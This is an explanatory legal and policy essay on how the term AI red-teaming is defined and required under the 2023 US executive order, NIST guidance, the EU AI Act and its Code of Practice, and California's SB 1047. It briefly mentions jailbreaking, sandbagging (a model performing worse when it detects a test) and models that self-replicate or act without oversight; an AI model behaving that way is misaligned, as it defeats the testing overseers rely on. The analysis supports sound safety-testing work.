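# The definition of AI red-teaming in NIST guidance, the EU AI Act and other law after 2023

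## The 2023 US definition and how NIST reworded it

AI red-teaming is the testing of an AI system to find its flaws, usually by acting as an attacker would. AI companies were already doing it when President Biden gave the term a legal definition in an executive order of 30 October 2023. Over the next year, the same idea appeared in guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, in the European Union's AI Act, in US state legislation and in a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute. These texts differ in their wording and in the consequences for a developer who runs no test.

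The term comes from security work, where a red team attacks an organisation's systems as an enemy would and a blue team defends them. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) traces this arrangement to military role-play. The US military used the name as early as the 1960s for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

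### Section 3(d)

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often carried out under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. A second sentence describes the usual practice rather than adding to the definition. Specialised red teams "most often" do the work, using adversarial methods to look for problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or unwanted behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

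The order requires only a structured test meant to find flaws in an AI system, because it qualifies the other features it describes with "often" or "most often". Nobody has to play an attacker or come from outside the company. The order does not define "structured". Presumably a written plan and a record of results would be enough, and an employee casually typing insults into a chatbot would not qualify.

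The order also defines "AI system" broadly, as any software, hardware, tool or application that runs wholly or partly on AI. It defines a model as the component that turns inputs into outputs. A model that testers can query seems to count as an AI system, even before anyone has built a product around it.

Two hypothetical tests show how broad the order's definition is. In the first, a company invites ordinary users, who know no attack techniques, to talk to its chatbot and note any discriminatory answers. In the second, specialists question an unreleased model to find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Both are AI red-teaming under the order. Discriminatory output is one of the order's examples of a flaw, and the first test qualifies without any attack because the order describes adversarial methods only as what red teams "most often" use. The second test is a search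 for misuse risks, and most security professionals would recognise it as red-teaming even without the order's definition.

### What the definition was for

Biden's order uses the term in several places, two of which mattered most to developers. Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines to enable AI developers, especially those building "dual-use foundation models", to conduct red-teaming tests. These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such use.

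Section 4.2 then told Commerce to make the developers of these models report to the government. Their reports had to include each model's results in red-team testing based on NIST's guidance, along with whatever the company had done to improve those results. Since the guidance did not exist yet, the order named four dangers to cover in the meantime:

- help for non-state actors in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons
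- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself

Case B falls under the first of these, but Case A falls under none of them, so its results would have stayed with the company while the interim list applied.

Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of red-team tests but did not require them to run any. During the interim period, a company had to give the government the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on the four dangers, so a company that had done no testing had no results to report. The wording for the period after NIST's guidance is less clear and could be read as assuming that companies would run tests, but the requirement was still to report results.

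A broad definition is useful in a reporting duty because a company cannot withhold an alarming result by arguing that its testers were not real attackers. The same breadth would be a weakness in a law that requires companies to test, as the EU AI Act does for the most capable models, because a company could comply by running the least demanding exercise that fits the definition.

### The proposed Commerce rule

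Commerce first gathered the information through a mandatory survey, which it sent to companies on 26 January 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule (Federal Register, 2024). Developers would have to notify the bureau every quarter if they had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters at the time.

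The proposed rule repeats the order's definition word for word, except that the second sentence begins "In the context of AI, red-teaming" instead of "Artificial Intelligence red-teaming". But the bureau dropped the reference to NIST's guidance from the reporting duty. Companies would report results from "relevant AI red-team testing", and the rule does not specify which tests are relevant.

The bureau also described red-teaming more narrowly to the press than in the proposed rule. Its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), says that red-teaming efforts "involve testing for dangerous capabilities". Case B fits that description, but Case A fits only the definition in the proposed rule.

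The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) advised that a company that failed to report would have risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Apparently, a company could have complied by truthfully reporting that it had tested nothing.

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the instruction to collect the reports. The bureau had also relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry. That statute remains in force, so a later administration could in principle ask the same questions again.

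### NIST's versions

NIST published two documents in July 2024 that describe AI red-teaming. It wrote both under clauses of Biden's order that called for companions to two existing NIST frameworks, not under the clause on red-teaming guidelines. Neither document is written like a testing standard, and neither is the one that the reporting duty referred to.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts NIST's advice on secure software to AI models. Its glossary cites the order and copies the first sentence of the order's definition of AI red-teaming. It omits the second sentence, which mentions red teams, adversarial methods and examples of flaws. This leaves a very broad definition of red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities.

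The body of SP 800-218A, however, lists red teaming as one of several forms of code testing, alongside penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system) and adversarial testing. If these are separate, red teaming must be narrower than the glossary suggests, but the document does not explain how. It also states that it covers only cybersecurity risk. Cases A and B both meet the glossary definition, but neither is obviously a cybersecurity test, because a chatbot can insult some of its users, and a model can explain how to culture a pathogen, without being hacked.

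The second document is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and usually called AI 600-1. It is a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI. It places red-teaming under "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups, surveys and field tests, where someone from a corporate security team would not expect to find it.

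AI 600-1 describes red-teaming twice within two pages. The first description stays close to the order's. It describes a structured exercise that probes an AI system for flaws, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with its developers. NIST added "inaccurate" to the order's examples of flaws, which now read "inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". This broadens the definition considerably, because a structured search for mistakes that neither harm nor discriminate against anyone, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a museum, now counts as red-teaming.

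In the second description, red-teaming is "an evolving practice" that aims to identify how a model or system might behave badly, work out how that could happen, and "stress test safeguards". This is closer to the security meaning, because stress-testing a safeguard involves pushing against it. The passage has a closing quotation mark but no opening one, which suggests that NIST took the words from another source, though it names none. NIST did not reconcile the two descriptions, so a reader can cite its guidance to define red-teaming either as attack or as any organised search for errors.

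AI 600-1 is more specific about who does the testing. NIST describes four types of team:

- **General public.** Ordinary users, with no need for technical skill, bring their own experience to the task. They may work from instructions, and large groups do better.
- **Expert.** Specialists in a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity do the testing.
- **Combination.** Experts and the public work together, for instance with experts checking or rewriting prompts that members of the public wrote. NIST suggests this where specialists are hard to recruit.
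- **Human and AI.** A generative model does part of the testing alongside people, which can cost less than people alone and may bring out different harms.

Case A is a general-public exercise and case B an expert one, so both count under NIST's wording, as they did under the order. Case B fits poorly under the heading, because a closed test of an unreleased model for weapons knowledge is hardly public feedback. NIST also advised that teams know the subject and the social setting in which people will use the system, and that someone analyse the results further before an organisation acts on them. In this passage, NIST does not specify what a test must cover or when a model has passed it.

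### Too broad, or too vague

Before NIST published its guidance, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected to the order's definition. They pointed out that traditional definitions of red teaming centre on imitating an attacker, while the order's is "clearly not limited to security" and doesn't require an attack. They read it as an umbrella term that arguably covers penetration tests, automated scans and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). They worried that an organisation that treats these methods as interchangeable may do one and believe it has done them all, even though they find different things.

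Geiger and Chopra's second worry, which has had less attention, was that some red-teamers might lack legal protection. US law gives some protection to people who probe software for security holes in good faith. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into a discriminatory answer has found a flaw under the order's definition, but perhaps not a security flaw, so it was unclear whether the protection applied. An outsider who ran case A without the company's permission would have been red-teaming as the order defines it, possibly at legal risk.

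In Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023), published the day after Biden signed the order, Brian J. Chen of the research institute Data & Society complained that enthusiasm for red-teaming had sidelined measures such as impact assessments. His colleague Ranjit Singh said that red teams are useful when someone has specified the problem, but that nobody had yet settled what these models should be allowed to produce.

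The most thorough criticism came from Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They examined six red-teaming exercises, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it, or what to publish afterwards. Two exercises involved six or seven months of testing before release. In others, crowdworkers or conference visitors spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some who were short of time kept repeating the kinds of attack they found easy. Testers found harmful behaviour in every exercise, but no developer withheld a model as a result.

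Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Their leading example is hate speech. Case A has the same difficulty, because two testers may well disagree about whether an answer discriminates, and the order contains no way to settle it.

Discussing the order, they asked whether red-teaming is concrete enough to build rules on ("the stuff of policy") or better suited to rallying support ("the stuff of vibes"). They concluded that treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of safety that reassures people without protecting them. They did not want to abandon red-teaming, which in all six exercises exposed problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer, such as which threat the test addresses, what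 resources the testers have, and what would count as success.

This criticism is partly unfair to Biden's order, which used the definition to decide which results companies must hand over. A loose term is good enough for that purpose. The criticism applies more strongly to using the definition in a law that requires testing. NIST linked to the paper at the end of its list of team types. The list partly answers the question of who should take part, but it doesn't cover the harder questions about thresholds and success.

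### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later writers have tried to use AI 600-1, and their experience shows its vagueness better than the wording alone. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot exercise from autumn 2024 that comes close to case A. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Getting a spoiler out of a system that should withhold it is a fair test of a safeguard, even though a spoiler is far less serious than a biological weapon.

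The organisers then took red-teamers from among the 30 highest scorers to a security conference that October, where they attacked office software from four companies and assessed AI 600-1 as a framework for red-teaming. Kennedy and colleagues report a standing complaint that risk lists of this kind are too general to apply in most tests without adapting them to the setting. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues more optimistically that developers can turn the actions NIST suggests into test objectives and acceptance criteria. Even if they can, each developer would be writing its own criteria, so two companies could follow the same guide and hold their models to quite different standards.

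Researchers also disagree about whether to restore the attacker to the definition. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), three of whom had worked on the 2024 critique, want AI red-teaming treated as a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, with imitation of an adversary as its defining feature. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams in which the two groups hardly overlapped. None of the AI papers reported the groundwork that security teams do before an attack, such as agreeing the terms of the engagement or scanning for weaknesses, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. They argue that real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is an AI component.

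On that view, case B clearly counts as red-teaming, provided the specialists behave as a would-be weapon maker might. Case A probably does not, because its users aren't imitating anyone. Sinha and colleagues accept that red teams may look for social harms, and they also present the opposing view that AI differs enough from ordinary software to need its own methods. One problem for their position is that a discriminatory answer can reach a user without any attacker, so if red-teaming requires an adversary, someone still has to look for those answers under another name.

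Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue instead in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the practice is too narrow. They find that it focuses on flaws in individual models, although many failures arise from the way models, users and surroundings interact. This criticism seems compatible with the view that the definition is too broad, since it concerns how people do red-teaming.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades policies on red-teaming using a rough five-step scale, from no mention to comprehensive requirements with specific methods and scenarios. AI 600-1 seems to belong on the middle step, which is for policies that mention red-teaming "with some guidelines".

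### What survives

Revocation ended the order's legal force but left NIST's documents in place. SP 800-218A was still on NIST's list of final publications in May 2026, and in April 2026 NIST's catalogue record still described it as supporting the revoked order. In March 2026, NIST's online glossary still included the first sentence of Biden's definition under *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, with SP 800-218A as its source. The entry did not mention that the definition came from a president's order or that another president had revoked that order.

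AI 600-1 (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) also remains available. NIST marked its publication page as updated on 8 April 2026 but made no visible change of substance. The abstract, authors and citation match the December 2025 version, and the page still describes the profile as a product of Executive Order 14110.

A real change may come from the framework that AI 600-1 supplements, since NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says version 1.0 is under revision. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction covers the framework, not AI 600-1. If NIST applied it to both, the advice in AI 600-1 to recruit demographically diverse red teams would be an obvious candidate for removal, and the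 mention of discriminatory outputs, on which case A depends, might be another.

Both documents are currently voluntary for private companies under federal law. They have legal weight only where another law refers to NIST's guidance, as some state legislation does.

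## Adversarial testing in the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to carry out "adversarial testing", which roughly means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm. This goes further than Biden's order, which made companies report the results of tests they had chosen to run. The Act mentions "red teaming" only in an annex, as an example of adversarial testing.

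### The duty

Article 55(1)(a) applies to "providers", the Act's word for companies that develop a model and put it on the market. They must "perform model evaluation", so reviewing training data or company policy is not enough. The evaluation must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", although the field had few standard protocols when legislators wrote this requirement.

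The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". A provider is therefore in breach if it only runs benchmarks, or if it does thorough adversarial testing but keeps no record. The testing must also be done "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", so a test for some other kind of flaw does not satisfy the duty.

The words "of the model" matter because the Act distinguishes models from systems. According to the European Commission, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Article 55 does not prohibit a provider from testing its model through a chatbot, but the test must produce information about the model itself.

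The duty covers only "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are models with "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), a tenth of the threshold in the proposed US reporting rule. A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

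A systemic risk must be specific to those high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale from the developer to the businesses and people who use the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Article 3 of the Act defines 68 terms, but not adversarial testing or red teaming. The closest description is in Article 15, on the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, which describes "adversarial examples" as inputs designed to make a model err. This covers only one kind of attack and does not specify what a test under Article 55 must contain.

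Under Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should evaluate a model particularly before first putting it on the market. Their own staff or independent outsiders may do the testing, as appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but do not create duties.

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documents that providers must keep. They include, "where applicable", a detailed description of the measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". The "and/or" lets a provider rely entirely on its own staff. "Where applicable" is puzzling, since Article 55 requires adversarial testing by every provider this part of the annex covers. The phrase was presumably meant for other items in the same sentence, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

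The "e.g." makes red teaming one kind of adversarial testing. Biden's order had the relationship the other way round.

### Did the phrase come from the United States?

Under the European Parliament's position of June 2023, providers of foundation models (the term then used for large general-purpose models) would have had to "demonstrate through appropriate design, testing and analysis" that they were dealing with foreseeable risks, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. This was the position's main testing duty, and it did not mention adversaries.

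Red-teaming was part of the negotiations by 24 October 2023, six days before Biden signed his order. Spain, which then chaired the Council of the EU, the body that represents member states' governments, had circulated a plan for that day's negotiating session. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), published the same day by the European AI Forum, an industry association, describes the plan. Every provider of a foundation model would document the results of internal red-teaming, and "very capable" models would also undergo external red-teaming by vetted testers.

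EU negotiators were therefore discussing a red-teaming duty before the order was issued. The final wording is harder to trace. On 7 November, after the order, Spain proposed that the Commission use "adversarial evaluations by internal or qualified external red teams" for the most powerful models, according to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). When Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 9 December, Parliament's announcement listed adversarial testing among the new duties. *Annex XI* (2024) of the EU AI Act included the reference to red teaming by May 2024, two months before the Act was officially published.

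The US order influenced at least one group trying to shape the negotiations. On 1 December, researchers at Stanford CRFM (2023), a centre that studies foundation models, published a compromise text that included a duty to "adversarially evaluate models" and report red-team results. They attributed their focus on internal red-teaming directly to the order and also drew on the G7's voluntary code of conduct. The proposal came from outside the negotiations, and no document shows that the legislators used it.

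The idea of outside testers may plausibly also have come from the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) cited that law when it called for vetted researchers to inspect models by methods such as red-teaming. The European AI Forum compared Spain's vetted testers to the "trusted flaggers" who report illegal content under the same law. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, lists the Digital Services Act among the sources of the final compromise, alongside Parliament's text and the Council's structure. The order may still have influenced the wording, but the evidence does not show any borrowing.

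### Vagueness, and the Code's answer

Before the testing duty was final, companies complained that it was vague. The European AI Forum supported red-teaming in principle but objected that the testing requirements were "of a general nature and not further defined". In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google wrote that the industry had not settled how much access testers should have, which vulnerabilities they should look for or how they should disclose them. It also doubted that there were enough qualified people, and wanted providers to disclose their testing methods but not the results.

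These companies had an interest in lighter rules. But *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, also found no clear consensus on how to conduct red teaming, what skills it takes or what it should lead to.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code for providers, was published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter defines neither adversarial testing nor red-teaming. The chapter lists "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing" as examples of evaluation methods, alongside benchmarks and simulations, so they appear optional.

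A stricter clause requires providers to assess their safeguards "including under adversarial pressure", for example by jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The glossary defines whatever follows "including" as a minimum, so adversarial testing is required. How thorough the test must be depends on how much the provider relies on those safeguards to judge the model's risks acceptable.

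A provider that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or caused a serious incident. For its most capable models it must also update its report every six months, with some exceptions. Between full assessments it runs lighter checks at points it chooses.

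Under the Code, testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, a requirement close to the definition of red-teaming that Sinha and colleagues favour. Testers must also guard against "sandbagging", where a model performs worse because it detects a test. They should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

The Code goes beyond the Act on staffing. Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are evaluating, which a doctorate or three years of relevant work might show. They also get access, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings and to a version with few or no safeguards.

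Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, whereas the Act would accept internal testing alone. A provider can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if the provider searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The second exception addresses Google's concern about a shortage of testers, but it could let providers avoid outside evaluation by searching half-heartedly.

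The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, also provides some of the legal protection that Geiger and Chopra feared US red-teamers might lack. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who study a model after its release and follow certain rules. Signatories can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

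The provider must send a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, although the office may allow a short delay. The report contains all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, a description of the testers' methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Google had argued for disclosing methods instead of results, but it signed the Code.

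CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models. But the chapter sets no common pass mark. Each provider defines the level of risk it will accept and justifies that choice to the AI Office.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies through other adequate means, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

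### The two test cases

Case B, the specialists' test for help with biological weapons, clearly falls under Article 55 if the model is in the regulated category. Under the Code, every signatory must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Just asking the model for a recipe and recording its refusal would not satisfy the Code, however, because a real weapon-maker would try to get round the refusal.

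Case A, the ordinary users' check for discriminatory answers, faces two obstacles. The first is that the discrimination may not be a systemic risk. The Code lists non-discrimination among the concerns signatories must consider when looking for further risks, and it treats discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk. But a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker chatbots discriminate too. A provider would have a stronger reason to include discrimination among its systemic risks if, for example, thousands of employers were screening job applicants with products built on its model.

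Case A is also hard to classify as adversarial testing because nobody in it is trying to make the model fail. If the company asked its users to provoke discriminatory answers, the exercise would look much more like adversarial testing, though qualified evaluators would still have to run it to meet the Code's standard. As it stands, case A resembles "collecting end-user feedback", which the Code lists as a way to monitor a model after release. NIST, by contrast, listed red-teaming under public feedback.

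### Enforcement and standards

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

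A provider that skips adversarial testing risks a fine, but the European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The page was still online in September 2026 and mentions no use of the new powers, but the Commission wrote it before they took effect.

The EU AI Office may lack the capacity to supervise general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

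DLA Piper's *EU bodies reach provisional agreement on AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament and Council provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to amend the Act. The Commission's original proposal centred on a delay for high-risk AI systems. According to Lawfare, that delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

A technical standard may eventually supply the missing definition. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025) is a planned international specification on red teaming whose scope includes "definitions and terminology". The project began in April 2025, and the German standards body still listed it as unfinished in August 2026 (DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025)). Europe's standards bodies have drafted a cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but it covers AI systems rather than the models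 that Article 55 regulates.

A provider gains a legal presumption of compliance with Article 55 only by following a harmonised standard, which European bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Publishing the red-teaming specification would therefore not by itself settle what Article 55 requires.

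## California's SB 1047 and later US state laws

SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, would have required developers to test for catastrophic harm. Its definitions and duties never use the term "red-teaming", although people on both sides of the debate used it. Legislators passed SB 1047 in August 2024, ten months after Biden's order, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

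### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning a covered model. The number of operations matches the threshold in Biden's order. Lawyers at Covington wrote on the firm's blog, Inside Global Tech, that the bill drew on concepts from the order and that the cost condition was meant to exclude small companies.

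Developers had to test for "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

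Case B, in which specialists test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, falls under the first of these. Case A, in which ordinary users look for discriminatory answers, falls under none of them, because insulting users is not a critical harm, however many are insulted.

The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The specialists in case B would therefore have needed to compare the model's answers with public information. For example, a model that reproduces a textbook chapter on bacteria adds little danger, even if the chapter sounds alarming.

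The testing duty had two stages. Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol that identified a testing procedure. The procedure had to take "reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model, or a modified copy of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, such as further training, new tools or the removal of safeguards. Showing that the finished chatbot refused dangerous requests would hardly have been enough, because someone might remove the safeguards that made it refuse.

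SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess, before releasing the model, whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep the record for as long as the model was available plus five years. The EU AI Act requires providers to document adversarial testing, but not in enough detail for others to replicate it. But SB 1047 gave outsiders no general right to rerun the tests, so replication would have depended on the developer's cooperation.

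From 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed the law and its own protocol, and could have done so without attacking the model.

The bill also required developers to "consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST. NIST had published AI 600-1 a month before the bill passed, so its descriptions of red-teaming might have influenced developers' tests through this requirement. But a developer could consider the guidance and still choose a different method.

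A developer that skipped the tests would have broken the law, unlike a company that ran no red-team tests under Biden's order. California's attorney general could have asked a court to order compliance. The main financial penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a training run that used $100 million of computing power, a first violation could have led to a penalty of up to $10 million. The penalty would have applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a missed test on a harmless model would probably not have led to a large fine.

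### The outside experts in the April draft

The 16 April draft of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closer to requiring red-teaming. It focused on "hazardous capabilities", meaning a model's ability to enable the gravest harms. A capability counted even if it appeared only after modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". Developers had to describe in their protocols how their testing incorporated such modifications.

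This is red-teaming in substance, since the experts would be trying to elicit the most harmful behavior the model was capable of. It is narrower than the definition in Biden's order, which requires neither outsiders nor any attempt to elicit such behavior. But the draft was loose enough that a developer might have claimed it could estimate, without hiring outside experts, what they would achieve.

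The reference to outside experts was removed in June. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that includes marked-up bill text, shows the phrase deleted from both places. The committee explained that it was rewriting the bill in terms of the risk of critical harm because the older wording alternated confusingly between harms and capabilities. It gave no separate reason for removing the reference to experts.

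Successive drafts also lowered the standard that tests had to meet. Under the April draft, a developer needed tests that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. By June, the tests had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk. The final bill required only a procedure for evaluating the risk with reasonable care. Similarly, the April draft required many developers to implement NIST's relevant guidance, whereas the final bill required them only to consider it.

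Legislators removed from the bill the outside experts who would try to make a model dangerous, but they strengthened the role of outside auditors, who would check the paperwork. Audits were optional in the early drafts, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, argued that large companies should not be "grading their own homework". The June amendments made audits compulsory from 2028, and the final bill brought the date forward to 2026.

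### Red-teaming in the debate

Supporters cited red-teaming as evidence that the bill required little that was new. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quoted 2023 testimony to the US Senate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who described how outside experts had tested GPT-4 in "a process known as 'red teaming'". The committee also noted that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had promised the White House to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts.

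The comparison is weaker than it looks because Altman's red-teamers looked for false information and hateful content as well as help with weapons, and most of that work would have been irrelevant to a law on mass casualties. The companies' promises were also voluntary, and a company that already tests its models may still object to a law that lets a court decide it tested them badly.

Opponents cited red-teaming as evidence that the federal government was already addressing the problem. A coalition of industry associations told the committee that Biden's order required companies to share "the results of all red-team safety tests". The coalition also said that NIST was working on testing guidelines, and argued that separate state rules would leave developers unsure which standard applied. It wanted the US AI Safety Institute to finish its work before California tied any duties to that work.

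The first part of this argument overstates the order, which imposed only a duty to report, so a state law requiring testing would have filled a gap. The coalition's point about the missing standards was stronger, because neither NIST nor anyone else had settled how to show that a model was safe enough to release.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, partly conceded the point. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he kept the reference to outside guidance open-ended because it was not yet possible to specify all the appropriate guidelines in detail. But he argued that testing was prudent for any model above the threshold, since existing models already showed "warning signs". The Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, quoted a similar warning from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that developers of more capable systems would need to check carefully for catastrophic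 abilities. This warning is a reason to test, but it does not show that anyone knew how to test reliably.

Even some supporters doubted that developers could make the measurements the bill required. The Future of Life Institute warned that preliminary tests would find it "extremely challenging" to show whether a model could cause $500 million of damage. It wanted to remove that figure, so that any model able to assist with attacks on critical infrastructure would need safeguards, however much damage the attacks were likely to cause. The figure stayed in the bill.

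A more practical dispute was about timing. Early drafts let developers seek an exemption before training a model if they could rule out hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the coalition, called this a "catch-22" because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The Senate committee replied that developers only had to determine whether they could rule out those capabilities, and that those who could not could still train the model with precautions. In June, the Assembly committee sided with the critics and removed the exemption.

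The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had few doubts about testing itself. It called basic risk assessments "the bare minimum" and noted that they broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to follow. It also estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill. Developers would therefore have had some time to improve their methods before the bill's duties applied.

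Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the bill would make developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". If the threats were imaginary, better tests would be no reason to support the bill.

### The veto and SB 53

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July 2025 analysis that quotes the message. But he objected that SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also criticised its focus on the largest models, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The industry coalition had made the same point to the Senate committee.

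Newsom then set up a working group on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out its recommendations. The July version of the bill would have made large developers publish their testing procedures "in specific detail" and state how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. Committee amendments added yearly audits from 2030.

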